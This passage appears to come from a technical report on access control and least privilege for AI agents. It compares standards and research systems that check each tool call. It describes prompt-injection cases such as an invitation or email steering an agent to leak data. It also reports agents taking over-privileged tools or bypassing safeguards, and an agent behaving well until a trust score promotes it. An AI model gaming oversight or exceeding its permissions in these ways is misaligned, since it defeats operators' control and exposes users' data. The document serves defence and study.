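| Context-dependent allow | Deny | A match with the user's request | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting records after the user asked for a clean-up of test data |
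| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little information, or conflicting signals | Suspend | Changing credentials outside the maintenance period |

To conform to AARM, a policy engine must be able to evaluate an action together with its context. A tester could have the agent send the same email twice, once after reading a public price list and once after reading customer records. Under a suitable rule, the first email should go out and the second should not. A product that treats both emails the same lacks the required ability, however strict its other rules are.

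The third class needs more caution than the second because false context may cause the system to allow an action it would otherwise deny. In the second class, context can only block actions that would otherwise be allowed, so an attacker who corrupts it can do little beyond disrupting the agent's work. AARM's context includes tool output, which Errico warns may contain hostile instructions. An engineer could reduce the risk by basing exceptions only on the user's original request, saved before the agent reads anything else.

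AARM also uses "semantic distance", a measure of how far an action has moved from the original request. This could reveal an agent that drifts from its task through a series of plausible steps. But it could also flag an unusual action that the task requires, or miss a harmful one that closely resembles the request. A tester could fail a product on this measure only if the operator had decided beforehand how to calculate it and what threshold to use.

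Errico proposes four places to put the system. Each sees different things and leaves a different gap.

| Architecture | Where the check runs | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Between the agent and its tool servers | Actions that do not use the protocol |
| SDK instrumentation | In a software library inside the agent program | Code in the same program that avoids or alters the library |
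| Kernel eBPF | In the core of the operating system | The meaning of an action, because the check sees files and connections instead of tasks |
| Vendor integration | In the service that hosts the agent | Actions the vendor does not expose |

AARM accepts all four architectures, so a buyer would learn little from "AARM-compliant" about how hard the check is to bypass. The contract should also name the architecture. A company could combine a gateway, which can read the recipient of an email, with an operating-system check that blocks direct connections.

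The system must also produce a tamper-evident receipt that links each action to its context, the decision and the outcome. One way to make such records is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A tester can change one character and see whether verification fails. That test would not reveal an action the system never recorded. The chain also would not expose somebody who altered an entry and rewrote every later one, unless another party held a copy of a recent fingerprint.

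### Should an agent earn its privileges?

Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor specification defines four privilege rings and assigns each agent to one based on a trust score. Microsoft's *OWASP Compliance* describes the rings as running from kernel (ring 0) to untrusted (ring 3). The runtime also limits each agent's processor use, memory and time, and can terminate an agent instantly.

The rings are modeled on a feature of computer processors, which lets the core of the operating system control the whole machine from ring 0 and restricts ordinary programs to an outer ring. A word processor stays in the outer ring however long it runs without crashing, because its job needs nothing more. A trust score adds a different idea, that an agent can gain access through good conduct.

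This conflicts with least privilege. Suppose an agent has summarised invoices perfectly for six months, and its high score moves it into a ring where agents may send payments. Its work still does not require sending payments, so the promotion only gives an attacker more to gain from hijacking it.

Past conduct is also weaker evidence than it appears. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a month, that rate would mean about 30 failures. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, and an attacker can make that assumption false by writing a new kind of message.

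An agent can withstand real attacks and still be vulnerable. The most resistant model in the prompt injection competition could well withstand 100 similar attacks in a row, and its score would rise throughout. An agent with information about how the score works could also behave well until it reached its target ring.

Ranking all privileges on a single scale creates another difficulty. A customer service agent may need to email outsiders but never change system settings, while a maintenance agent needs the reverse. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so they have no correct order. Putting both sets in the same ring gives each agent access it does not need.

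Using a score to take privileges away is easier to justify than using one to grant them. When an agent makes several forbidden requests within a minute, the runtime can narrow its access before any employee has read the log. The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend reducing an agent's independence after failures. Mistakenly reducing access interrupts work, but it usually does less harm than mistakenly expanding it.

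A company could combine the approaches by allowing an action only if both the task and the ring permit it. A low score could then remove permissions, but a high score could not add any that the task lacks. To check this, the tester would give an invoice agent the highest score, request a payment and expect a refusal. In a second test, the tester would lower the score halfway through a task and check that the change applies to the next tool call.

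### One file leaving the company

Errico's main example makes it possible to compare the documents. A user asks for a summary of third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email customer data to an outside partner. AARM's sample rule denies the email because three conditions are true:

1. The tool is email.
2. The recipient's address is outside the company's domains.
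3. The agent has read personal data during the session.

The rule's wording leaves two gaps. An upload to a file-sharing site would not meet the first condition, and a confidential price list with no personal data would not meet the third. AARM requires a system that can run such rules, but the company still has to write enough of them.

Financial firms also have controls from FINOS, a Linux Foundation body whose members include banks and technology companies. Each control in its Common Cloud Controls has assessment requirements that state a circumstance and what the service MUST then do. For example, when a cloud service replicates data, it must send the copies only to explicitly trusted destinations. When anyone tries to access the service, it must log who tried, when, and with what result. These requirements are easy to test, but they concern cloud services in general. FINOS covers agents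 in a separate AI governance framework, which includes guidance on least privilege.

| Document | What must someone check before the file leaves? | Where? | What record remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS (April draft) | Whether policy allows the tool and recipient, and whether a person approved, if the action counts as high-impact | The agent's runtime or a policy engine | At Level 2, a tamper-evident log of the user, parameters, policy version, approval and outcome |
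| Agent Control Standard | Whatever the company's policy specifies | A hook in the agent platform | A trace of the agent's steps, and an inventory of its components |
| AARM | The recipient, the data read earlier and the fit with the user's request | Any of the four architectures | A tamper-evident receipt with the action, context, decision and outcome |
| Agent Hypervisor | Whether the agent's ring permits the action | The runtime | To explain the decision, it would need the score and ring at that moment |
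| FINOS cloud controls | Whether the destination is trusted, when the service replicates data | The cloud service | A log of the identity, time and result |

AARM, the Hypervisor and the AISVS draft could therefore treat the same file differently. If the file contains no personal data and the agent has a high trust score, AARM's sample rule would not block it, and the Hypervisor might allow it because of the score. Under the AISVS draft, the runtime might have to wait for a person's approval, because the approval clause covers external notifications. The draft does not specify whether every email with an attachment counts as an external notification, so the company has to define the term.

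For this action, the documents work better together than separately. The Agent Control Standard could supply the hook, AARM could supply the history of what the agent has read, and AISVS could supply the rule that an approval applies to one exact file and recipient. A network barrier would still have to block routes that bypass the hook.

### Where the documents conflict

Combining the AISVS draft with the Agent Control Standard raises a problem about who makes the access decision. A Level 2 clause in the AISVS draft requires application logic or a policy engine to enforce access decisions, "never by the AI model itself". The Agent Control Standard uses a Guardian Agent. If the guardian is ordinary software that compares an address with a list, there is no conflict. If it is a second language model that reads and assesses the email, a strict reading of the AISVS clause excludes it, while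 a looser reading excludes only the model that runs the agent. The strict reading is safer for access decisions because text that deceives the first model may also deceive the second. A model could still refuse a request that the software would allow, without having the power to grant permission.

AARM's exceptions can also conflict with AISVS. The AISVS draft requires the runtime to block any action that violates a hard constraint, such as a deny rule, while AARM sometimes lets context override a denial. A company that adopts both must separate absolute prohibitions from defaults that a user's request can lift. Otherwise, two engineers could interpret the same deny rule differently, and each could cite a specification in support.

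Deferring an uncertain action is safe only while the action stays suspended. Errico requires the system to track deferred actions and preserve their order, but the company still has to decide what happens if nobody responds. An explicit rule, such as refusing the action after 30 minutes, would prevent a product from treating silence as consent.

### Authors, products and proof

Many of the people who write these documents work for companies that could profit from them. BriefGlance names Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company, among the coordinators of the Agent Control Standard. Fogel's employer, Pillar, is a founding contributor and sells AI security. Standard hooks would help such companies connect their products to other firms' agents. Microsoft sells cloud services that many agents run on. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security assessments and would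 gain customers if AISVS became popular. Errico, by contrast, describes himself as an independent researcher and wants common requirements in place before the market settles on proprietary systems.

Commercial interest affects what suppliers are likely to propose. A security company has more reason to recommend another layer of monitoring than to suggest removing the agent's access to email, which would cost the customer nothing. Commercial interest doesn't make a clause wrong, though, and suppliers know a great deal about how their products fail.

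The main public evidence of adoption is the makers' own statements. Pillar describes adopting the Agent Control Standard across its platform. Joch's *AgBOM*, from a project outside OWASP, says its inventory implements OWASP's specification. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* points to versions of its software for four programming environments, and another Microsoft page matches features of the company's toolkit to OWASP's risks. These examples show that engineers can build from the documents, but none is an independent conformance result, and a feature that matches the name of a risk may still fail under attack.

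Independent testing would be most useful for the records, because a company normally produces the logs others use to judge it. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one attempt to make such evidence verifiable. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed TRACE and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Attestation generally means cryptographic evidence of which software ran and in what environment. It could help an outsider confirm that the approved policy engine was running when the file left the company, though the engine might have been correctly applying a bad policy that let the file leave.

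## How are task limits turned into access decisions that software can enforce?

Attestation can show that the approved policy engine was running, but the engine still needs rules to decide which calls a task requires. These rules come from the user's request, the operator's policy and any authority one agent passes to another. Software has to combine them each time an agent proposes an action.

### One tool call, from request to record

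A principal is a person, organisation or program to which a system can assign authority and responsibility. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers. In one of their examples, an employee asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. An attacker has added a line to one invitation asking for the employee's salary details to be sent to an outside address.

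| Layer | Principal | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | The employee who wants the summary |
| 1 | Operator | The company that runs the assistant and sets its rules |
| 2 | Main agent | The assistant, which plans the work and proposes calls |
| 3 | Sub-agent | None, though a helper that read the calendar would belong here |
| 4 | Tool | The calendar, HR and email services |

Tools need particular care because they have two roles. The calendar service holds data that needs protection, and it also delivers the attacker's text. A system therefore has to track both who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. The assistant's calls then go through four stages:

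1. Identity: the assistant proves which program it is, and its identity record connects it to the company and the employee.
2. Delegation: the system turns the request into a task envelope, a list of limits that software can check. The envelope allows the assistant to read this week's calendar and nothing else.
3. Policy check: the enforcement point allows the calendar read and labels the returned invitations as untrusted. The assistant then proposes to look up the employee's salary and email it outside. The enforcement point refuses both calls, because the envelope covers neither and the request for them came from untrusted text.
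4. Record: the log stores the principals, the rule that applied, the source labels and the outcome. The employee sees a readable version and can confirm the refusal or override it once.

Neither refusal requires software to recognise the invitation as malicious. Rewording the line to get past a filter would not help an attacker, because the envelope would still not include email.

As with AARM's four architectures, where the check runs matters. A wrapper around the email tool cannot distinguish this message from one the employee requested, and a sub-agent can avoid a check in the agent's runtime by taking another route. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking both at the tool and in the runtime.

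*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. These frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they do not authorise each call, so an assistant with an email tool can email anyone.

### Seven requirements and their gaps

From failures like these, Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorising agents.

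| Requirement | What it demands | What they find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every call leads back through a verified chain of principals | A way to rebuild the chain when each organisation verifies only its own part |
| Explicit delegation | A grant names the operations, resources, recipients, time limit and purpose | A way to express an ordinary-language task that a service can check without trusting the model |
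| Shrinking authority | Nobody passes on more than they received | Proof that authority shrank when frameworks describe permissions differently |
| Combined-effect limits | The task limits what many permitted actions can add up to | Any mechanism that ties total information use to the task |
| Validity over time | Authority ends with the task, and cancellation works midway | Cancellation that reaches sub-agents, stored data and waiting calls |
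| Enforcement at the call | An independent component can refuse or change each call | A standard that puts such a component in front of every call |
| Tamper-resistant records | Logs identify the responsible person and support an investigation | A way to match logs across organisations while protecting privacy |

They then compared the requirements with ten families of mechanism, including OAuth, sandboxes and capabilities. Two authors rated each combination independently and then settled their differences. Combined-effect limits were the only requirement that no family covered more than partially. Several systems handle enforcement at the call well, but no standard requires a product to include it. The ratings cover only the sources they reviewed, so a company's unpublished system could do better.

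Surapani and colleagues put attributability, enforcement and records first for a single agent with a fixed set of tools inside one company. The other requirements become more urgent as agents start to delegate and to discover new tools. Even attributability seems difficult in practice. In a 2026 survey they cite, from the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, though such surveys may not represent organisations in general.

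### Authority that can only shrink

A principal may delegate some or all of the authority it holds, but never more. Suppose a user may read documents A and B and make payments. The operator allows its agents to read A and B. The main agent asks a sub-agent to summarise A.

| Principal | Authority |
|---|---|
| User | Read A, read B, pay |
| Operator's policy | Read A, read B |
| Grant to the sub-agent | Read A |

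The sub-agent's effective authority is the intersection of the three sets, meaning the actions that appear in all of them:

{read A, read B, pay} ∩ {read A, read B} ∩ {read A} = {read A}

The user can make payments, but the sub-agent cannot, because the operator's policy excludes them. The sub-agent cannot read B because the main agent did not pass on that permission. A tester should also add "pay" to the sub-agent's grant and request a payment. If the payment goes through, the software is relying on the grant instead of calculating the intersection.

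Some tokens have the rule built in. A macaroon is a token that any holder can add restrictions to, and Biscuit tokens allow the same with a fuller policy language. Before handing over a token, the main agent could add "document A only" and "until 3 p.m.", and the sub-agent could not remove either condition. But the service that receives the token has to be able to interpret the conditions, and services from different companies have no shared vocabulary for them.

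Other systems do not narrow authority at all. Surapani and colleagues found that in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a hosted service for building agents, one agent calls another under permissions attached to its role. The second agent does not receive a narrower set of the permissions the user delegated. A helper whose role covered A and B would therefore keep access to both, even for a task involving only A.

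*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which applies the rule to coding agents. CapScope predicts which permissions the task needs before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output. Ordinary software validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on permissions for the whole task. When the main agent delegates work, it proposes a grant for the sub-agent, which must stay within that ceiling. Hostile text in a source file could still lead the main agent to give a sub-agent the wrong permissions from within the ceiling, but it could not raise the ceiling.

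The rule only prevents permissions from growing as they are passed down the chain. If the user has administrator rights and everyone in the chain passes on all of them, each step complies with the rule and the last sub-agent is still an administrator. Reducing permissions at each step does little good unless the starting grant is narrow.

### What OAuth and the Model Context Protocol carry

An OAuth token has an expiry time and a list of permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. Despite their name, these scopes describe the agent's privilege, not the user's task.

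The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. Under the rules of 28 July 2026, an agent's client software connects to a tool server over the web as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and SHOULD name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client finds the authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for those scopes. It MUST state which tool server the token is for. The user then gives consent.
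3. The client attaches the token to every request. The tool server MUST check that the token was meant for it, and MUST NOT accept or forward any other.
4. If a later request needs more access, the server SHOULD refuse it and name the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a larger token.

The third step removes one source of confused deputies. A token for the calendar server does not work at the payment server, so a malicious calendar server cannot reuse it there.

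The rules still leave several ways to end up with too much access. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should not follow these rules, and should take credentials from their environment instead. If a server does not name the scopes it needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. This list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a server lists every scope it supports, clients that follow the rule will request them all.

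Permissions also accumulate, because a client that asks for a larger token combines the new scopes with all those it requested earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this rule to long tasks that need extra privileges as new information arrives. The rule prevents an agent from losing access halfway through a job. But an agent that needs files:write once, at step 3 of 50, may hold it for the remaining 47 steps. *CreepScope* (2026) states that "Pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties." A server can approve each call correctly while the agent keeps permissions it has finished using.

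An agent can request scopes gradually without accumulating more than it needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services. An agent that took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step ended with the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. This result does not show how long the agent keeps each permission, which an operator could limit by issuing a separate short-lived token for each stage of a task.

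Coarse scopes cause more trouble when agents work in chains. In another of Surapani and colleagues' examples, a user wants the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, for at most $1,500. The main agent passes the job to a booking agent, which finds an $847 fare and calls the payment service. The service can verify the booking agent's token and perhaps a limit on the amount. It has no standard way to check whether the user asked for Tokyo or cancelled the trip a minute ago. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can carry structured details such as amount and recipient, but the companies still have to agree on what the fields mean. The Model Context Protocol covers only the connection between one client and one server, so it does not fill this gap.

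### Systems that check each call

Researchers have built software that enforces finer limits than OAuth scopes can express. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a policy between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each with four parts:

- an effect, which is either allow or forbid
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a maximum amount or an approved recipient
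- a fallback, which stops the agent, asks the user or returns an error message

Progent decides whether to allow a call without using a language model. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

In Progent, a language model writes the policy for each task and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the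 call because no rule allows sending email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent treats proposals that narrow the policy differently from proposals that widen it. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for a counterexample. Replacing one Slack recipient with another counts as widening, even though the policy still allows only one, because it permits a message that the old policy would have blocked. Widening needs approval.

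The solver cannot determine whether a wider policy serves the user, so a person or another system has to decide. In the example, the legitimate to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by email and both require new tools.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to redirect agents doing banking, travel, chat and office tasks. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, every request to widen the policy was approved, to simulate a careless user. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, though some models completed slightly fewer. For Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks without Progent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

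Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes from the user's request before reading anything an attacker could have planted. When Shi and colleagues switched off all later policy changes, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded only 2.5% of the time. With a person reviewing the policies, the rate fell to zero, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious recipient. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

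These figures measure protection against harmful actions more than against excessive reading, because the AgentDojo test allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. Shi and colleagues also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, since booking a hotel was part of the task. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that Progent does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers.

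*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) selects from the permissions that online services already offer. It is meant to avoid both handwritten policies, which require expertise, and language models that police other models. As Xu describes the method, it ranks one OAuth scope above another if the first authorises everything the second does. An integer program then treats each scope as either chosen or not chosen and finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. The user approves the result. Somebody has to assign a weight to each scope, so the result depends on that person's judgement even though the search is exact.

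Neither method deals well with calls that are acceptable individually but harmful together. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which follows information from call to call. It uses mandatory access control, in which the operator sets rules that agents cannot override. The operator labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent then builds a graph of the information passing between them, including messages between agents and material from earlier conversations. Each policy specifies a path through the graph and whether to allow it, block it or ask the user.

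In a smart home, for example, a guest may leave messages and the owner may unlock the front door. The guest leaves a message telling the agent to unlock the door, and the owner asks the agent to read the messages. The owner has the right to read messages and unlock the door, but a policy can still prevent a guest's message from causing the agent to unlock it. Ji and colleagues showed that a similar attack remained practical against an agent with SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to resist planted instructions.

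SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo and in InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool, completed up to 34% fewer and wrongly blocked up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools.

SEAgent's perfect score rests on the assumptions that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile text prompts them to. The US Key Practices assume the opposite about agents and expect them to look for weaknesses. The score is therefore good evidence about hijacked agents but weak evidence about agents that overstep without an attacker.

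*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which builds its limits from the user's choices. It offers the user several boundaries to choose from, rather than asking them to allow or deny a call. The boundaries differ in the inputs, destination, data sensitivity and side effects they cover. For instance, if the user allowed the agent to read one project folder, later reads in that folder would go through without another prompt.

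The three systems faced different tests, so the table does not rank them.

| System | What it checks | Result against attacks or overreach | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | Tool names and arguments | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or no loss of completed tasks |
| SEAgent, from Ji and colleagues | Labels and the path of information | No successful attacks on two benchmarks | Little loss of completed tasks, and few false alarms in most tests |
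| ConLeash, from *Options, Not Clicks* | Whether a call stays inside a boundary the user accepted | Caught 99.4% of escalations in recorded traces, and 278 of 291 boundary crossings in real sessions | Let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a question, with 8.2 milliseconds of delay per step |

ConLeash's two detection rates are similar, but the second is more informative for a deployer because it comes from 50 real sessions. ConLeash missed 13 crossings in those sessions, or about one for every four sessions. A company could accept that rate for reading project files but probably not for making payments.

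### When permitted actions add up

Individually permitted actions can together produce a forbidden result in several ways, which need different remedies. In the simplest case, a total grows too large. The gateway's daily payment limit handles this because software can add up payments.

Another is a flow from a permitted source to a permitted destination. In Ji and colleagues' Android example, one app can read email credentials but cannot use the internet, while a second has internet access but no credentials. Together they can send the credentials out, and two agents could do the same. SEAgent's graph can catch such flows, as can other forms of information-flow control, which label data by source or sensitivity and restrict where it may go.

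Labels can make an agent useless if they spread too easily. If everything the invoice agent writes after reading one outside email counts as untrusted, the agent could be unable to file its own summary. CaMeL, another information-flow system, avoids some of this problem by deriving a fixed plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and reduces its usefulness.

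Inference is the hardest to control, because no protected record has to leave the system. Suppose an HR tool reports only total salaries for groups, to keep individual salaries private. An agent asks for the total for a team of ten and gets $612,000. It then asks for the total without Dana and gets $548,000. Both queries were allowed, but the difference reveals Dana's salary of $64,000. Database researchers have long known about such attacks and counter them by adding noise to the answers or auditing the queries. Surapani and colleagues warn that these remedies don't carry over directly to an agent that combines a calendar, emails and location records in ordinary language.

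Teams can set some limits before deployment. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role, a classifier that selects from that set for each task, and a list of combinations that no agent may hold. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses permissions across several agents to find dangerous combinations before any agent runs. The work grows quickly with the number of permissions. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a team could review every pair but would struggle with the larger groups. Such a review would also miss the salary example, because it needs only one permission, used twice.

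Even when an operator cannot control what an agent infers, they can limit the information it receives. For example, the HR tool could refuse to give totals for any group that differs by fewer than five people from a group the agent has already asked about. A tester can check that rule with two queries. The rule would block one known method of inference but not all of them, since the agent might still learn a salary from an email.

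### Turning a sentence into permissions

All these systems need a statement of what the task requires. Writing a policy by hand for every request would take longer than many of the tasks, so researchers use language models to write the policies. Progent, CapScope and PAuth all start from the user's wording. PAuth, which Surapani and colleagues describe, divides the request into parts and derives narrow limits for each.

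*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that the task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. For the invoice task, a model might leave out access to the file store where a colleague saved one invoice and grant permission to send mail. Making the model more cautious would stop it from granting the mail permission but might cause it to leave out more permissions that the task needs.

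Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The paper proposes that agents compare the authority different plans require as part of planning, before they act. This could reduce unnecessary requests, but a hijacked agent may ignore the comparison, so an outside check would still have to enforce the limit.

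Surapani and colleagues point out that letting a model define its own limits is circular, because a manipulated model could write itself a permissive policy. Progent and CapScope reduce this risk by generating the first policy before the model reads any outside content. This protects the first policy from planted text, but the policy can still be wrong if the request is ambiguous or the model misunderstands it.

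For repeated work, the better option is a template, a set of permissions that the operator approves once for a category of task. A "Summarise invoices" template, for example, could always grant read access to one mail folder and one file-store folder for 30 minutes. The model then only has to pick the right template, and a tester can check each template in advance. Unusual requests would still need their own policy, preferably one the user can read and narrow.

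### No single smallest set

Least privilege sounds as if it has one correct answer for each task. Xu tested this with the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For each permission s, let M(s) be the set of operations it authorises. The reach of a grant F, which may contain several permissions, is everything those permissions authorise together:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), for every s in F

The grant is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a reach that is a proper subset of its own. A task can therefore have two minimal grants, each allowing something the other does not.

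Google's data service BigQuery provides an example. An agent that has to read a project's metadata can use either of two minimal grants:

| Grant | Operations authorised | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company worried about leaks would prefer the first, which reaches fewer services, while one worried about damaged data would prefer the second. Neither is the least privilege in every respect, and this ambiguity remains even though the task is a precise operation, not a description in ordinary language.

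Xu found more than one minimal grant for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and directories, depending on the type of access. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the companies' tables, so nobody knows how often working agents have this problem. The gap between the companies suggests that permission design matters, since Google's scopes are more finely divided.

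Scoring permissions on a single scale hides differences that matter when choosing between them. An application that has to list and create certain access grants can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which Graph accepts requests) or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft rates both at 4 on its scale of 1 to 4. Xu also compared competing grants by total operations, operations that change something, services reached and administrative powers. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the two grants in opposite order.

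AI models were good at avoiding plainly excessive grants but less good at choosing among the rest. Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants and asked for the one with the least additional authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four risk measures and better on at least one. No preference among those risks would justify such a choice, yet checking only whether the grant was minimal would pass nearly all of them.

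An operator can make the requirement testable by stating which sufficient grant to prefer. For example, the permission service MUST choose the sufficient grant with the fewest operations that change something, and MUST break ties by choosing the grant with the fewest operations in total. In the BigQuery case, it would choose the read-only grant. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, which is more useful for rare, important grants than for hundreds of routine ones.

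Microsoft and Google could remove many of these dilemmas by offering narrower permissions. Until they do, an operator can put a gateway in front of the service that allows only the metadata read. With either grant, the agent can then perform one operation through the gateway instead of 286 or 565. The gateway should hold the token itself, because anyone who obtained the token could bypass the gateway and do everything the token authorises.

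## Can instructions to the agent count as a limit?

Because a gateway takes time to build, an operator may write the limit into the agent's instructions instead, such as "Read the project's metadata and do nothing else." This satisfies a requirement that the operator tell the agent its scope, and a tester can confirm it by reading the instructions. But if the requirement is that the agent be unable to delete data, an instruction is not enough, because the agent still holds a token that can delete data.

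Instructions could still give useful protection if agents nearly always followed them. The evidence on whether they do comes from a large experiment with simulated tools, several incidents in the summer of 2026, and attempts to rerun some of those incidents while giving the agent different information.

### Stronger tools than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 544-scenario test in which most agents often chose tools with more privilege than they needed. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones. If the task is to answer a question about tomorrow's meetings, one tool might read only the calendar, while another can also search email and files.

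Any of the six tools can complete the task. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this in every scenario, because an agent does nothing wrong by picking a broad tool when the narrow ones can't do the job. The narrow tools can return temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Within five turns, the agent can retry the same tool, try another narrow one or move to a broad one. Yang and colleagues count the use of a broad tool as over-privileged if at least one narrow tool remains untried.

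The rates varied widely, from 64.9% of scenarios for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to about 3% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Faults made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool too early in 53 scenarios, or just under 10%:

| Narrow tools GPT-5.2 had tried first | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| One | 13 |
| Two | 35 |

The definition is strict. A human engineer might also use the administrator's tool after two narrow tools have failed, and the agent has no guarantee that the third narrow tool will work. But a connection error does not create a need for more authority. An operator who tested the agent only while everything worked would have seen just five of the 53 cases.

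Most agents were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on the records of people the task didn't involve. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, used the broad tool at a rate of 45.7% in scenarios where that tool bypassed a safeguard and 13.1% where it affected more users or systems.

Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. One was to instruct the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. These security instructions reduced over-privileged choices, but less so once the narrow tools began to fail, the situation the last instruction was meant to cover.

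Another was AgentAlign, an existing training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It raised Ministral-8B's refusal rate on a test of harmful tasks from 0% to 79.5%, but the model's tool choices hardly improved, and those of a second model became worse. An agent trained to refuse harmful requests can still use an administrator account to look up a meeting.

The third remedy was to train the agents specifically on privilege use. They first learned from worked examples, then practised in simulation, where they scored highest for finishing a task with narrow tools and lowest for going straight to a broad one.

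| Model | Training | Over-privileged before | Over-privileged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | To refuse harmful requests | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | To refuse harmful requests | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | To prefer narrow tools | 64.9% | 27.0% |

The three models that received the privilege training lost little general ability, keeping at least 95.8% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. But even the best of them made an over-privileged choice in 18.9% of scenarios.

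Because the tools were simulated and interchangeable, the experiment could separate the agents' preferences from their abilities, which is rarely possible in a real deployment. But the setup was so simple that the percentages are a poor forecast for a company with hundreds of overlapping tools, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The agents broke no access rule, since all six tools were available to them. An operator could have cut the rate of choosing broad tools to zero for every model by removing those three tools, and every task would still have been possible.

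### A limit that nobody stated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned what agents may do when an operator intends a limit but neither states nor enforces it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access open, partly so that agents could download tools.

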